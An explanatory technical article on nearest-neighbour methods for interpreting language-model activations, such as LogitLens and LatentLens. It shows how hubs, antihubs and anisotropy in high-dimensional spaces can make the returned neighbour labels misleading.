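# Hubs and uneven geometry in nearest-neighbour explanations of neural network activations

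## How nearest-neighbour explanations of activations work

A nearest-neighbour explanation describes an activation in a neural network by the stored activations most similar to it. An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that the network computes for one piece of its input at one stage of processing. People cannot read these numbers directly, so a researcher compares the new activation with a large collection of others, each labelled with a word or sentence, and uses the labels of the closest few as a description. The method is easy to try first because it needs little or no extra training and produces ordinary words.

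A nearest-neighbour explanation can be wrong without any obvious sign, because the method always returns a list of words that looks like an explanation. A few stored vectors may come back as neighbours of nearly every activation, whatever the activation represents. Or a few directions in the space may determine the result of nearly every comparison, so that closeness has little to do with meaning.

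### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in where they split the text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing model internals to non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In the largest version of GPT-2, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), that table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each.

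The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, drawing partly on the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The vector for "bank" therefore starts out the same in every sentence and comes to differ according to whether the words before it were about rivers or loans. The vector at one token position after one layer is called an activation, and the sequence of activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream.

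After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a second table, the unembedding matrix, which also holds one vector per vocabulary entry. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both tables, while some other models learn two separate ones.

In models that accept images, a vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a small trained network maps that vector into the language model's embedding space. The resulting image tokens go through the same layers as the text. They don't correspond to any vocabulary entries, so interpreting an image token requires something else to compare it with.

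### Three ways to compare two vectors

Which stored vector is closest to an activation depends on the measure of closeness. For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the three stored vectors are "clocks" at (2, 0), "tower" at (4, 2) and "the" at (3, 9). Real activations have far more coordinates than this invented example, but the arithmetic is the same.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The dot product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, and a larger value means more similar. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

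| Stored vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "clocks" (2, 0) | **1.00** | 0.89 | 4 |
| "tower" (4, 2) | 2.24 | **1.00** | 10 |
| "the" (3, 9) | 8.06 | 0.71 | **15** |

Each measure ranks a different label first. "Clocks" has the smallest distance to the activation. "Tower" is twice as long as the activation but points in the same direction, so it has the highest cosine similarity. "The" points in a different direction and is far away, but it has the highest dot product because it is so long.

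Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same ranking once every vector is scaled to length 1, because the squared distance between two vectors then equals 2 minus twice their cosine. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, use this equivalence to argue that problems known to occur with Euclidean distance should be expected with cosine too. The dot product is equivalent to distance in this way only if all the stored vectors have the same length. For a given activation, it ranks each stored vector by its cosine multiplied by its length, which favours longer vectors for every activation they point even roughly towards.

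### Score, select, label

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, put several of these methods into one scheme. Call the activation to be explained the query, *h*, and the stored vectors *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, each with its label, the reference pool. Then:

1. Compute a score *s*ⱼ = *f*(*h*, *r*ⱼ) for every vector in the pool, where *f* is the chosen similarity.
2. Keep the *k* vectors with the highest scores. A typical *k* is 5 or 10.
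3. Return their labels.

The methods differ in what they put in the pool and which *f* they use.

| Method | Reference pool | Similarity | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmbeddingLens | Input embeddings, one per vocabulary entry | Cosine | A token |
| LogitLens | Unembedding vectors, one per vocabulary entry | Dot product | A token |
| LatentLens | Activations from a text corpus, at several layers | Cosine | A word in its sentence |

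EmbeddingLens is the simplest method. It suits image tokens at the input because the small network that produces them has learned to target the embedding space. It is less well justified deeper in the model, because activations there contain information from context that the embeddings lack.

LogitLens, introduced in a post by nostalgebraist, takes the activation after an intermediate layer, say layer 20, and treats it as if it were the output of the final layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) writes the calculation as *W*(Norm(*h*)), where *h* is the activation, *W* is the unembedding matrix, and Norm is the rescaling that the model always performs just before applying *W*. The top-scoring tokens show what the model would predict if processing stopped at that layer. For a passage containing "an aut…", GPT-2's prediction at intermediate layers was "oreceptor", and it changed to the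 correct "oregressive" only in later layers.

LogitLens is only loosely a neighbour method, because it ranks tokens by dot product. Its top token need not be geometrically close to the activation, as the example of "the" above showed. One advantage of the dot product is that the model itself uses it to compare a context with the possible next tokens, and at the final layer LogitLens reproduces the model's prediction. Cosine similarity is a comparison the researcher introduces. The two comparisons also capture somewhat different things. On an image containing the written word "couch", Krojer and colleagues got "couch" from LatentLens, while LogitLens gave "es" or "potato", both sensible ways to continue the word.

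LatentLens compares an activation with a pool of stored activations. In the main experiments, the researchers built the pool by running about three million image captions through the language model and storing activations from eight layers, with at most 20 versions of each vocabulary entry. A query's nearest neighbour can come from a different layer. For an image token from a patch of a clock tower, the nearest neighbour might be the activation at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", and the user sees the whole phrase. A model used as a judge rated more image tokens as interpretable with LatentLens than with the two older lenses, though a note about hubs was later added to the paper.

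The pool can also consist of whole inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes explanation by example, which Lipton traces to Caruana and colleagues (1999). After training a classifier, one takes the hidden-layer activations for a new case and reports the training examples with the closest activations, much as a doctor justifies a treatment by pointing to earlier patients. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) ties the examples more closely to the decision by passing the network's embedding to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which makes the prediction. The listed examples therefore determine the prediction, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds the pool from a stream of corpus activations,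 adding an activation as a new exemplar if it lies further than a set threshold from every stored exemplar. Later activations are interpreted using their nearest exemplar and the prompt it came from.

### What the list is supposed to show

A correct nearest-neighbour calculation is not enough to establish that an image token's activation encodes clocks, although someone who gets back "clocks", "clock" and "dial" will conclude that it does.

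Neighbours are informative only if they are specific to the query. Suppose "clocks" appears in the lists of 60% of the image tokens that show a clock and 2% of those that do not. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that a clock is present by 30. If it appears in 60% of the lists in both groups, seeing it does not change the odds, even when the picture contains a clock. Telling these two cases apart requires lists for many other queries. McCormick (2025) noticed that the vocabulary tokens closest to a vector were often all very frequent or all very rare, and began filtering such results out. He guessed that the vectors behind them might be harmless noise or might carry signals with no semantic content. Filtering removes these results from the display but does not show what the vectors represent.

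The similarity must also reflect content, which requires at least that the query and the pool share a coordinate system. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could behave exactly like GPT-2 even if every layer first rotated its vectors arbitrarily. No information would be lost, but LogitLens would return nonsense. This mostly doesn't happen in real models, probably because each layer adds to the previous vector instead of replacing it, but early layers are often still unreadable. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to try to fix this. Before applying the unembedding matrix, the lens multiplies the activation by a layer-specific matrix that captures how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts.

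Even in a shared coordinate system, vectors can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the input. Activations share a large offset from the origin, which makes the cosine between any two of them high, so Rumbelow subtracts a common centre from all of them before comparing them. A raw similarity score therefore means little without the typical score for unrelated pairs as a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives an extreme example: if random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 is less similar than the average random pair.

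Step 2 also always returns *k* labels, even when none of them fits the query. For example, a pool of image captions contains no good description of a line of computer code, but with *k* = 5, a query from code still gets five captions.

Even if all of this holds, the list concerns what information is present, not what the model goes on to use. Lincroft and colleagues make this distinction for LogitLens, noting that later layers may overwrite the top token and that information needed downstream may never reach the top of the list. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as replacing the activation with one from another input and checking whether the output changes. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether LatentLens readings relate to the model's behaviour.

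### Hubs, antihubs and anisotropy

The terms used to describe failures of specificity come from *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010). The paper counts, for each point in a dataset, how many other points have it among their *k* nearest neighbours. This count is the point's k-occurrence, N_k. In nearest-neighbour explanations, the N_k of a pool vector is the number of queries whose top-*k* lists include it.

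A hub is a pool vector whose k-occurrence is far above the average. An antihub appears in almost no lists, or none. Each query's list has exactly *k* places, so the average k-occurrence is *k* times the number of queries divided by the size of the pool. With 1,000 queries, *k* = 5 and 10,000 pool vectors, the average is 0.5, so a vector that appears in 400 lists is clearly a hub. A vector that appears in none may be a troublesome antihub, whose label no realistic query will ever reach, or the sample may just have lacked a query on its subject. Not every hub is an error. Nielsen and colleagues found that "the" and the comma are hubs among a model's most likely next tokens because they are very often plausible next tokens.

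Anisotropy is a different property. A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly over all directions, and anisotropic if it favours some. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be near zero in an isotropic space. The uneven spread may come from an offset that all the vectors share, or from a few coordinates with very large values. Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per coordinate, and Timkey and van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few of those terms dominated the total.

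Anisotropy concerns the directions of vectors, while hubs and antihubs concern how often points appear in other points' nearest-neighbour lists, and each can occur without the other. Radovanović and colleagues found hubs without anisotropy when they drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution that favours no direction and compared them by Euclidean distance, with *k* = 5. They summarised the k-occurrences by their skewness, which is zero when the distribution is symmetric and grows when a few points have very high counts. The skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions and 19.210 in 100. Hubs did not appear when they used cosine on the same kind of data, but they treat this as an exception that most practical data will not share.

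A space can be anisotropic without having hubs. If every point in the three-dimensional cloud is shifted by the same large distance in the same direction, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction from the origin, and any two have a cosine close to 1. The shift doesn't change the Euclidean distances between points, so every neighbour list stays the same and the skewness is still 0.118. Someone who measured only the average cosine would therefore think the space was badly damaged, even though counting neighbours by Euclidean distance would show nothing wrong.

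## Why a few points become neighbours of almost everything

Radovanović and colleagues found strongly skewed k-occurrences in 100-dimensional data with no clusters and no favoured direction, so hubs don't require faulty data or a badly trained model. Hubs arise because distances in high-dimensional data become nearly equal, and small differences then decide which points count as neighbours. Points near the middle of the data are, on average, slightly closer to the other points, so they become neighbours of many of them.

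### Distances become nearly equal

Suppose every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In 3 dimensions, the average distance between two points is 2.26 and the standard deviation is 0.95, which is 42% of the average. In 300 dimensions, the average distance is 24.5 but the standard deviation is still only about 1, or 4.1% of the average. About 99% of pairs are between 22 and 27 apart.

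This tendency is the concentration of distances. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for it. Let D be the distance between a random query and a random data point. If

Var(D) / E(D)² → 0

as the dimension grows, then the farthest data point ends up hardly farther from the query than the nearest one. More exactly, for any ε > 0, the probability that the largest distance is at most (1 + ε) times the smallest approaches 1. The proof divides every distance by the average distance. The rescaled distances have mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero, so each of them approaches 1. With a fixed number of data points, the smallest and largest approach 1 too, and so does their ratio. In the normal example, Var(D)/E(D)² falls from 0.18 in 3 dimensions to 0.0017 in 300.

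The theorem describes a limit as the number of dimensions grows, but the effect already appears by 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from a query as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, assuming a sample large enough for the average distance to lie between the smallest and the largest. If the ratio of variance to squared mean does not go to zero, the contrast between near and far points survives however many dimensions there are. This matters because the coordinates of real data are usually correlated. In one of their models, a single hidden factor *y* contributes *a*ᵢ*y* to coordinate *i*, and independent noise makes up the rest. For squared distances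 from the origin, the ratio then tends to

Var(*y*²) / (E(*y*²) + R)²

where R is the total noise variance divided by the sum of the *a*ᵢ². Suppose *y* is standard normal and every coordinate has *a*ᵢ = 1 and noise variance 1. Then R = 1 and the ratio settles at 2/(1 + 1)² = 0.5. If only the first 50 coordinates depend on *y*, R grows with every coordinate added and the ratio goes to zero. Extra coordinates destroy the contrast when they bring only noise, but not when they keep reflecting the same underlying structure.

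Neighbours can also stay meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. Beyer and colleagues point out that clustering doesn't help a query outside every cluster, because its distances to the clusters lose contrast in the same way. The code query in the earlier example, compared with a pool of image captions, could easily fall outside every cluster.

### Points near the centre have a head start

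To become a hub, a point has to be slightly closer than other pool points to a great many queries. Nearly equal distances alone don't produce this pattern. If the small remaining differences were pure chance, every pool point would appear in roughly the same number of neighbour lists.

The squared distance between a query *q* and a pool point *y* is

|*q* − *y*|² = |*q*|² + |*y*|² − 2 *q*·*y*

where |*y*| is the distance of *y* from the origin, which is also the centre of the data in this example. The first term is the same for every pool point, so it has no effect on the ranking. The last term depends on whether *q* and *y* happen to point in similar directions. The middle term, |*y*|², belongs to the pool point alone. A point with a small |*y*|² has an advantage for every query.

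We can estimate this advantage for standard normal data in *d* dimensions. A typical query *q* has |*q*|² close to *d*, and its dot product with a fixed point *y* is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation |*y*|. The squared distance from *q* to *y* is therefore approximately normal, with mean *d* + |*y*|² and standard deviation 2|*y*|.

Now let *d* = 300 and *k* = 10, with 10,000 points that serve as both pool and queries. The average k-occurrence must be 10, and each query's list holds the closest 0.1% of the pool. Squared distances from a typical query to points in the pool have mean 600 and standard deviation 42.4. After allowing for a slight skew, the closest 0.1% of points have squared distances below about 476.5.

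A typical pool point has |*y*|² = 300, so its squared distance to a query has mean 600 and standard deviation 34.6. The point enters a query's list only if that squared distance is at least 123.5, or 3.57 standard deviations, below the mean. This happens for about 0.018% of queries, or about 2 in 10,000.

The values of |*y*|² across the pool have a standard deviation of 24.5. A point closer to the centre, with |*y*|² two standard deviations below the mean, has |*y*|² = 251. Its squared distance to a query has mean 551 and standard deviation 31.7. To enter the query's neighbour list, that squared distance has to be only 74.5 below its mean, or 2.35 standard deviations. This happens for about 0.94% of queries, so the point enters roughly 90 lists.

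| Pool point's position | \|*y*\|² | Average squared distance to a query | Standard deviations needed to enter a list | Expected lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 standard deviations closer | 226.5 | 526.5 | 1.66 | about 480 |
| 2 standard deviations closer | 251 | 551 | 2.35 | about 90 |
| 1 standard deviation closer | 275.5 | 575.5 | 2.98 | about 14 |
| Typical | 300 | 600 | 3.57 | about 2 |
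| 1 standard deviation farther | 324.5 | 624.5 | 4.11 | about 0.2 |

In ordinary distance, the point that appears in 90 neighbour lists is only about 4% closer to the average query than the point that appears in 2. Their k-occurrences differ so much because neighbour lists depend on the extreme lower tail of the distances, where a small shift in the average distance changes the probability of appearing in a list by a large factor.

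The same advantage matters little in 3 dimensions. Even a point at the exact centre of the cloud would appear in only about 10 lists. Queries far from the centre have closer neighbours on their own side, so only queries near the centre list the central point. In 300 dimensions, two independent points are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so hardly any points lie on a query's own side. A point at the exact centre would have a squared distance of about 300 to a typical query, far below the cut-off of 476.5, and would appear in practically every list. Random sampling almost never puts a point there, but a pool that included an average of many activations would contain such a point.

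Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) proved in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* that the head start doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For any set of queries with mean *c*, the average squared distance from a point *x* to the queries equals |*x* − *c*|² plus a term that is the same for every *x*. Their proof uses one dataset as both pool and queries, but the algebra also holds when the two differ. If image tokens are the queries and stored text activations are the pool, the text activations closest to the average image token have the head start, and these may be far from the middle of the pool.

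For normally distributed data, Radovanović and colleagues compared a point at the expected distance from the centre with one a fixed number of standard deviations closer. They proved that, beyond some dimension, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps growing as dimension increases. The spread of those distances stays roughly constant. They left a formal proof linking this result to the skewness of k-occurrences for future work, but their simulations suggest that the link holds. In simulated normal data, the rank correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.88 in 20.

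### Intrinsic dimension matters more than vector length

Real data have correlated coordinates and usually form clusters, so the normal example might not apply to them. Radovanović and colleagues checked 50 real datasets, including biomedical measurements and text, using *k* = 10. The skewness of the k-occurrences had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of coordinates that could describe the data without losing information. Points along a straight line in a 1,000-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

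One of the datasets, on ovarian cancer, had 15,154 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 9.6, and its skewness was 0.76. Another, of movie reviews, had fewer coordinates (11,885) but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 55 and a skewness of 8.80.

They also shuffled the values within each coordinate across the data points. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the correlations between coordinates, which raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of coordinates. Skewness rose from 0.76 to 3.77 in the ovarian data, and considerably in most of the other high-dimensional datasets. This is better than correlational evidence, but it isn't a clean test because shuffling also breaks up any clusters.

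Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, left the skewness of three real datasets almost unchanged until only a small percentage of the dimensions remained. Skewness then dropped suddenly, at about the point where further reduction starts to discard information. So for a reference pool of activations, the number of dimensions is a poor guide to how severe the hubs will be, and compressing the vectors may not remove the hubs.

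In clustered data, hubs tend to be near the centres of their own clusters rather than near the overall mean. In one dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation between k-occurrence and distance from the overall mean was −0.11, compared with −0.69 for distance from the nearest cluster centre. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of clusters that made this correlation strongest.

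A large pool can have the same effect. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues generated sparse vectors that imitate word counts in documents (*Localized Centering*, 2015). With 2,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, k-occurrence had a correlation of 0.76 with similarity to the overall mean. With 10,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, hubs were stronger, but that correlation fell to 0.18. In this larger set, k-occurrence had a correlation of 0.77 with similarity to the mean of a vector's own 20 nearest neighbours. That comes close to restating that hubs have many similar vectors around them, but it does rule out the idea that all hubs are near one global centre, so subtracting the overall mean, a remedy discussed later, can't be expected to remove every hub. In four real document collections, skewness under cosine similarity rose as the researchers increased the sample from 100 to 4,000 documents, so a test on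 a small part of a reference pool may understate the problem.

### Is dimension really the cause?

Low and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2013. They attributed hubs to density gradients, where the data are denser in some regions than in others, rather than to dimension itself, according to the summary by Feldbauer and Flexer (2018) in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*. A normal distribution has a density gradient because it is densest at its centre. A uniform distribution inside a cube has one at the edges, where the density drops abruptly to zero.

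On this view, dimension matters for bounded data because it puts more of the space near an edge. In a cube with sides of length 1, the region within 0.05 of a face makes up 27% of the volume in 3 dimensions and more than 99.99% in 100. A point near a face has no neighbours beyond that face, so its nearest neighbours have to come from further inside. Radovanović and colleagues, who gave much the same account, proved that if uniformly scattered points continued beyond the cube, the nearest neighbour of a point inside would almost certainly lie outside once the dimension was high enough. Without those outside points, nearly every point has a different nearest neighbour, and points towards the centre are nearest neighbours more often. In their uniform data, skewness rose from 0.121 in 3 dimensions to 5.445 in 100.

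High-dimensional data with no centre and no edges don't have hubs, so high dimension alone can't explain them. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere are an example. Normal data compared by cosine produced no hubs in the previous section because the directions of normal vectors are also spread evenly, so under cosine no vector is more central than any other.

A theorem by Newman and Rinott (1985), discussed by Radovanović and colleagues, makes this precise for points with independent, identically distributed coordinates. For three random points X, Y and Z, let β be the correlation between X's distance to Y and X's distance to Z in a single coordinate. β is positive when some values are closer to the rest on average, and 0 when none are. For squared differences between normally distributed values, it is 0.25. The theorem lets the dimension grow first and then the number of points,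 so it describes data with many dimensions relative to points. When β is 0, the number of queries that have a given point as their single nearest neighbour follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, as it would by chance alone. When β is positive, the count for any given point tends to zero while its variance tends to infinity, so a few points become the nearest neighbour of almost every query.

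Low and colleagues are therefore right that high dimension is not sufficient to produce hubs, but neither is a density gradient. Hara and colleagues (2016) give a one-dimensional example. On a line with more points towards the middle, a point's nearest neighbour tends to lie on the side towards the middle, yet no point can be the nearest neighbour of more than two others, one on each side. This limit rises to 5 in two dimensions and 11 in three, and grows exponentially after that. The normal cloud in three dimensions has a steep density gradient but almost no skewness in its neighbour counts.

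Hubs need both an uneven distribution and enough dimensions to amplify the unevenness. In practice, the accounts differ in what one would try to change. Hara and colleagues (2016) drew 1,000 normal points in 1,000 dimensions and, when comparing two points, subtracted each one's squared distance to the centre. The skewness of the neighbour counts fell from 2.83 to 0.38, which shows that hubs can go away without reducing the dimension. The experiment doesn't show whether density or closeness to the centre is the more basic cause, since the subtraction removes both.

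Completely even data are mostly a theoretical case. Tomašev and Mladenić (2013), in *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs*, describe high-dimensional data without boundaries as uncommon in practical applications. Activations compared by cosine lie on a sphere, which has no boundary, once they are scaled to length 1. But this prevents hubs only if the activations cover the sphere evenly, and researchers have measured hubs in language models.

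### Every hub takes places from other points

The neighbour lists have a fixed number of places. With 10,000 queries and *k* = 10, there are 100,000 places, so a pool point that fills 400 of them leaves 400 fewer for the other points. In the extreme case, the same 10 points fill every list, and no other label in the pool is ever returned.

The fixed total guarantees only that some points fall below the average. How many appear in no neighbour list depends on the geometry, and in high dimensions it can be a large share of the pool. In the 300-dimensional example, about 180 of the 10,000 points are at least two standard deviations closer to the centre than expected, and this 1.8% fills about a third of all the places. Roughly a third of the points are antihubs, which appear in no list. They are the points farthest from the centre, and their large |*y*|² adds to their squared distance from every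 query, including queries that point in much the same direction.

Hubs also make neighbour relations one-sided. If a point in a shared pool appears in 400 neighbour lists, its own list still has only 10 places, so at least 390 of the points that list it are not in its list. Methods that correct the neighbour ranking use this asymmetry.

Antihubs are harder to notice than hubs when reading nearest-neighbour explanations. A hub's label recurs, so a reader who looks at enough lists may become suspicious. An antihub's label may be the best available description of an activation and still never appear, and nothing in the lists indicates that it is missing. Feldbauer and Flexer describe the information carried by antihubs as essentially lost. Finding antihubs requires counting k-occurrences over the whole reference pool, including the labels that no query returned.

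## Why activations crowd into a few directions, and what that does to cosine similarity

In most language models, activations are spread unevenly across directions. If they were spread evenly, cosine similarity would produce no hubs. The unevenness takes three forms, which affect a neighbour list in different ways.

### Three forms of unevenness

The simplest form of crowding is a common shift, where each activation is the sum of a large vector *m* that all activations share and a smaller deviation that depends on the input. A second form is an outlier dimension, a single coordinate with values so large that it accounts for most of the cosine similarity. In the third form, the activations are centred on the origin and no coordinate stands out, but they vary mainly along a few directions, each a mixture of many coordinates.

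These forms overlap. If an outlier dimension has nearly the same value for every input, it is a common shift along one axis. If its value varies widely between inputs, it is an example of the third form, with the variance confined to one axis.

The average cosine between random pairs detects only the common shift. If we draw pairs of activations independently, their average cosine equals the squared length of the mean of all activations after each is scaled to length 1. A cloud that is symmetric about the origin has a scaled mean of zero, so its average cosine is zero even if it varies along only two or three directions.

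In that case, the spread of the cosines changes. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.45 for 5. If activations with 1,000 coordinates varied evenly along only 5 directions, about one unrelated pair in six would have a cosine above 0.5. Such activations have a low intrinsic dimension, so they may have few hubs, but their neighbour lists would not reflect any content outside those 5 directions.

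### How the training loss pushes rare tokens one way

The first explanation of anisotropy in language models concerned the embedding table, not the activations in later layers. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao, He and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, to translate English into German, using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Almost every pair of word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, and the embeddings lay in a narrow cone. They called this representation degeneration. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method that learns one vector per word, were spread around the origin.

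The cause they proposed is visible in the gradient of the training loss. Let *h* be the model's final activation, *e*ᵢ the vector for token *i*, and *p*ᵢ the probability the model gives that token. The loss is −log *p*ₜ, where *t* is the correct next token, and its gradient with respect to *e*ᵢ is

(*p*ᵢ − δᵢₜ) *h*

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each vector against its gradient. The correct token's vector therefore moves towards *h*, in proportion to 1 − *p*ₜ, and every other token's vector moves away from *h*, in proportion to its own probability. A common token is often the correct one, so its vector moves both ways over the course of training. A token that never occurs in the training text only ever moves away.

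These movements accumulate if some direction *v* has a negative dot product with every final activation *h*. Moving the unused token's vector along *v* then lowers the loss in every context, and moving it further lowers the loss more, so its best position is infinitely far away. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final activations, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin. They argue that layer normalization, a standard rescaling step inside the model, makes this very likely.

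Rare tokens behave almost like unused ones. Two rare tokens are both absent from nearly every sentence, so their losses are nearly the same, and so are their best positions. However, the theory assumes that the convex hull of the final activations leaves out the origin, which means the activations are already offset to one side. It derives the offset in the token vectors from this offset but does not explain what causes the activations to be offset.

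Later in 2019, Ethayarajh measured the activations themselves. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reports that the average cosine similarity between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo, two other language models of the time, were also generally more anisotropic in higher layers. The only layer that wasn't anisotropic was ELMo's input layer, which builds word vectors from characters without using context. Ethayarajh suggested that adding context might itself cause the anisotropy.

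According to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025), Biś, Podkorytov and Liu then showed in 2021 that the cone came mostly from a shift shared by all the embeddings. Once their mean is subtracted, the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic, much like the shifted normal cloud in the first section.

In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel looked at individual coordinates of activations. In the last layer of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity.

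A coordinate with a large average value can raise every cosine together without changing which vectors are most similar, so *All Bark and No Bite* includes a second test. Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of 500,000 token pairs, deleted the top coordinates and computed them again. After they deleted three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. The figure was 4.6% after they deleted one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, and 99.8% after they deleted one from Word2Vec. In the affected layers, these coordinates were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text, so the cosines partly measured punctuation and position.

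### The same pattern outside text transformers

Rare tokens do not seem to be the whole cause of anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that read and write single characters or bytes, where almost no symbol is rare. These models seemed to be even more anisotropic than models that predict whole words or word fragments. All three families of speech model they tested, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer.

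Results for vision models were more mixed. The transformer MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer, so the paper's title is broader than its measurements support. Most of the convolutional networks, an older design for images, were isotropic too.

*Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) examined XLSR-53, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model. Random pairs of speech frames had an average cosine of about 0.5. The paper gives 0.46, but its formula and description disagree on whether this is the cosine or 1 minus the cosine, in which case the cosine would be 0.54. Nearly every layer had one outlier dimension. In layer 12, for example, the largest coordinate mean was 90, the second largest 15, and the median 0.9.

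The most extreme recent figure comes from Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, found that its raw final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 across 1,000 sentence pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. The states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement matched to about three decimal places in the coordinates the paper prints.

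An average cosine from one set of inputs is a poor guide to the average for another. When they averaged Mamba's outputs over all the tokens in a sentence, ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.453, while a standard set of 1,500 sentence pairs had an average of 0.9966.

### Proposed causes

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk noticed that the gradients in Gao and colleagues' argument cancel out. The probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the gradients over the whole vocabulary sum to (1 − 1)*h* = 0. Plain gradient descent therefore can't move the mean of the token vectors. Rare tokens may still bunch together on one side, but the other tokens have to balance them.

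Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. For the same gradient, a token that is 100 times rarer therefore takes a step about 10 times as large.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Plain gradient descent moves their vectors by +0.3*h*, −0.2*h* and −0.1*h*, multiplied by the learning rate, and these steps add up to zero. If the third token is 100 times rarer than the other two, Adam's scaling changes its step to −1.0*h*. The steps then add up to −0.9*h*, so the mean vector moves away from *h*.

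To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk gave all the token vectors the same scaling, a method they call Coupled Adam. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean token vector fell from 82% of the average vector length to 3%. In their largest model, with 2.6 billion parameters, it fell from 41% to 14%. They suspect the remaining shift comes from using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

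Of the proposed causes, this one has the best evidence, because the shift nearly disappeared when researchers changed this factor. The evidence applies to token vectors, which form the reference pools of EmbeddingLens and LogitLens. It doesn't establish why middle-layer activations, which LatentLens uses, are also shifted.

Godey and colleagues propose a cause inside the layers: self-attention, the step that lets one token position draw on others. It computes a "query" vector for that position and a "key" vector for each position it might draw on. The dot product of the query and each key sets how much attention the key's position receives. (This "query" is unrelated to the query in a neighbour search.) When they added the same shift to all the inputs of an untrained layer, its attention became sharper, meaning more concentrated on a few positions.

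They then followed a BERT-style model through training. The average query and the average key gradually came to point in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while attention became sharper. Training may favour sharp attention and produce the shift in queries and keys as a side effect, but the evidence from training is only that the two changes happened together in one model. Self-attention may be one cause of anisotropy, but it can't be the only one, because Mamba has no self-attention and is still extremely anisotropic.

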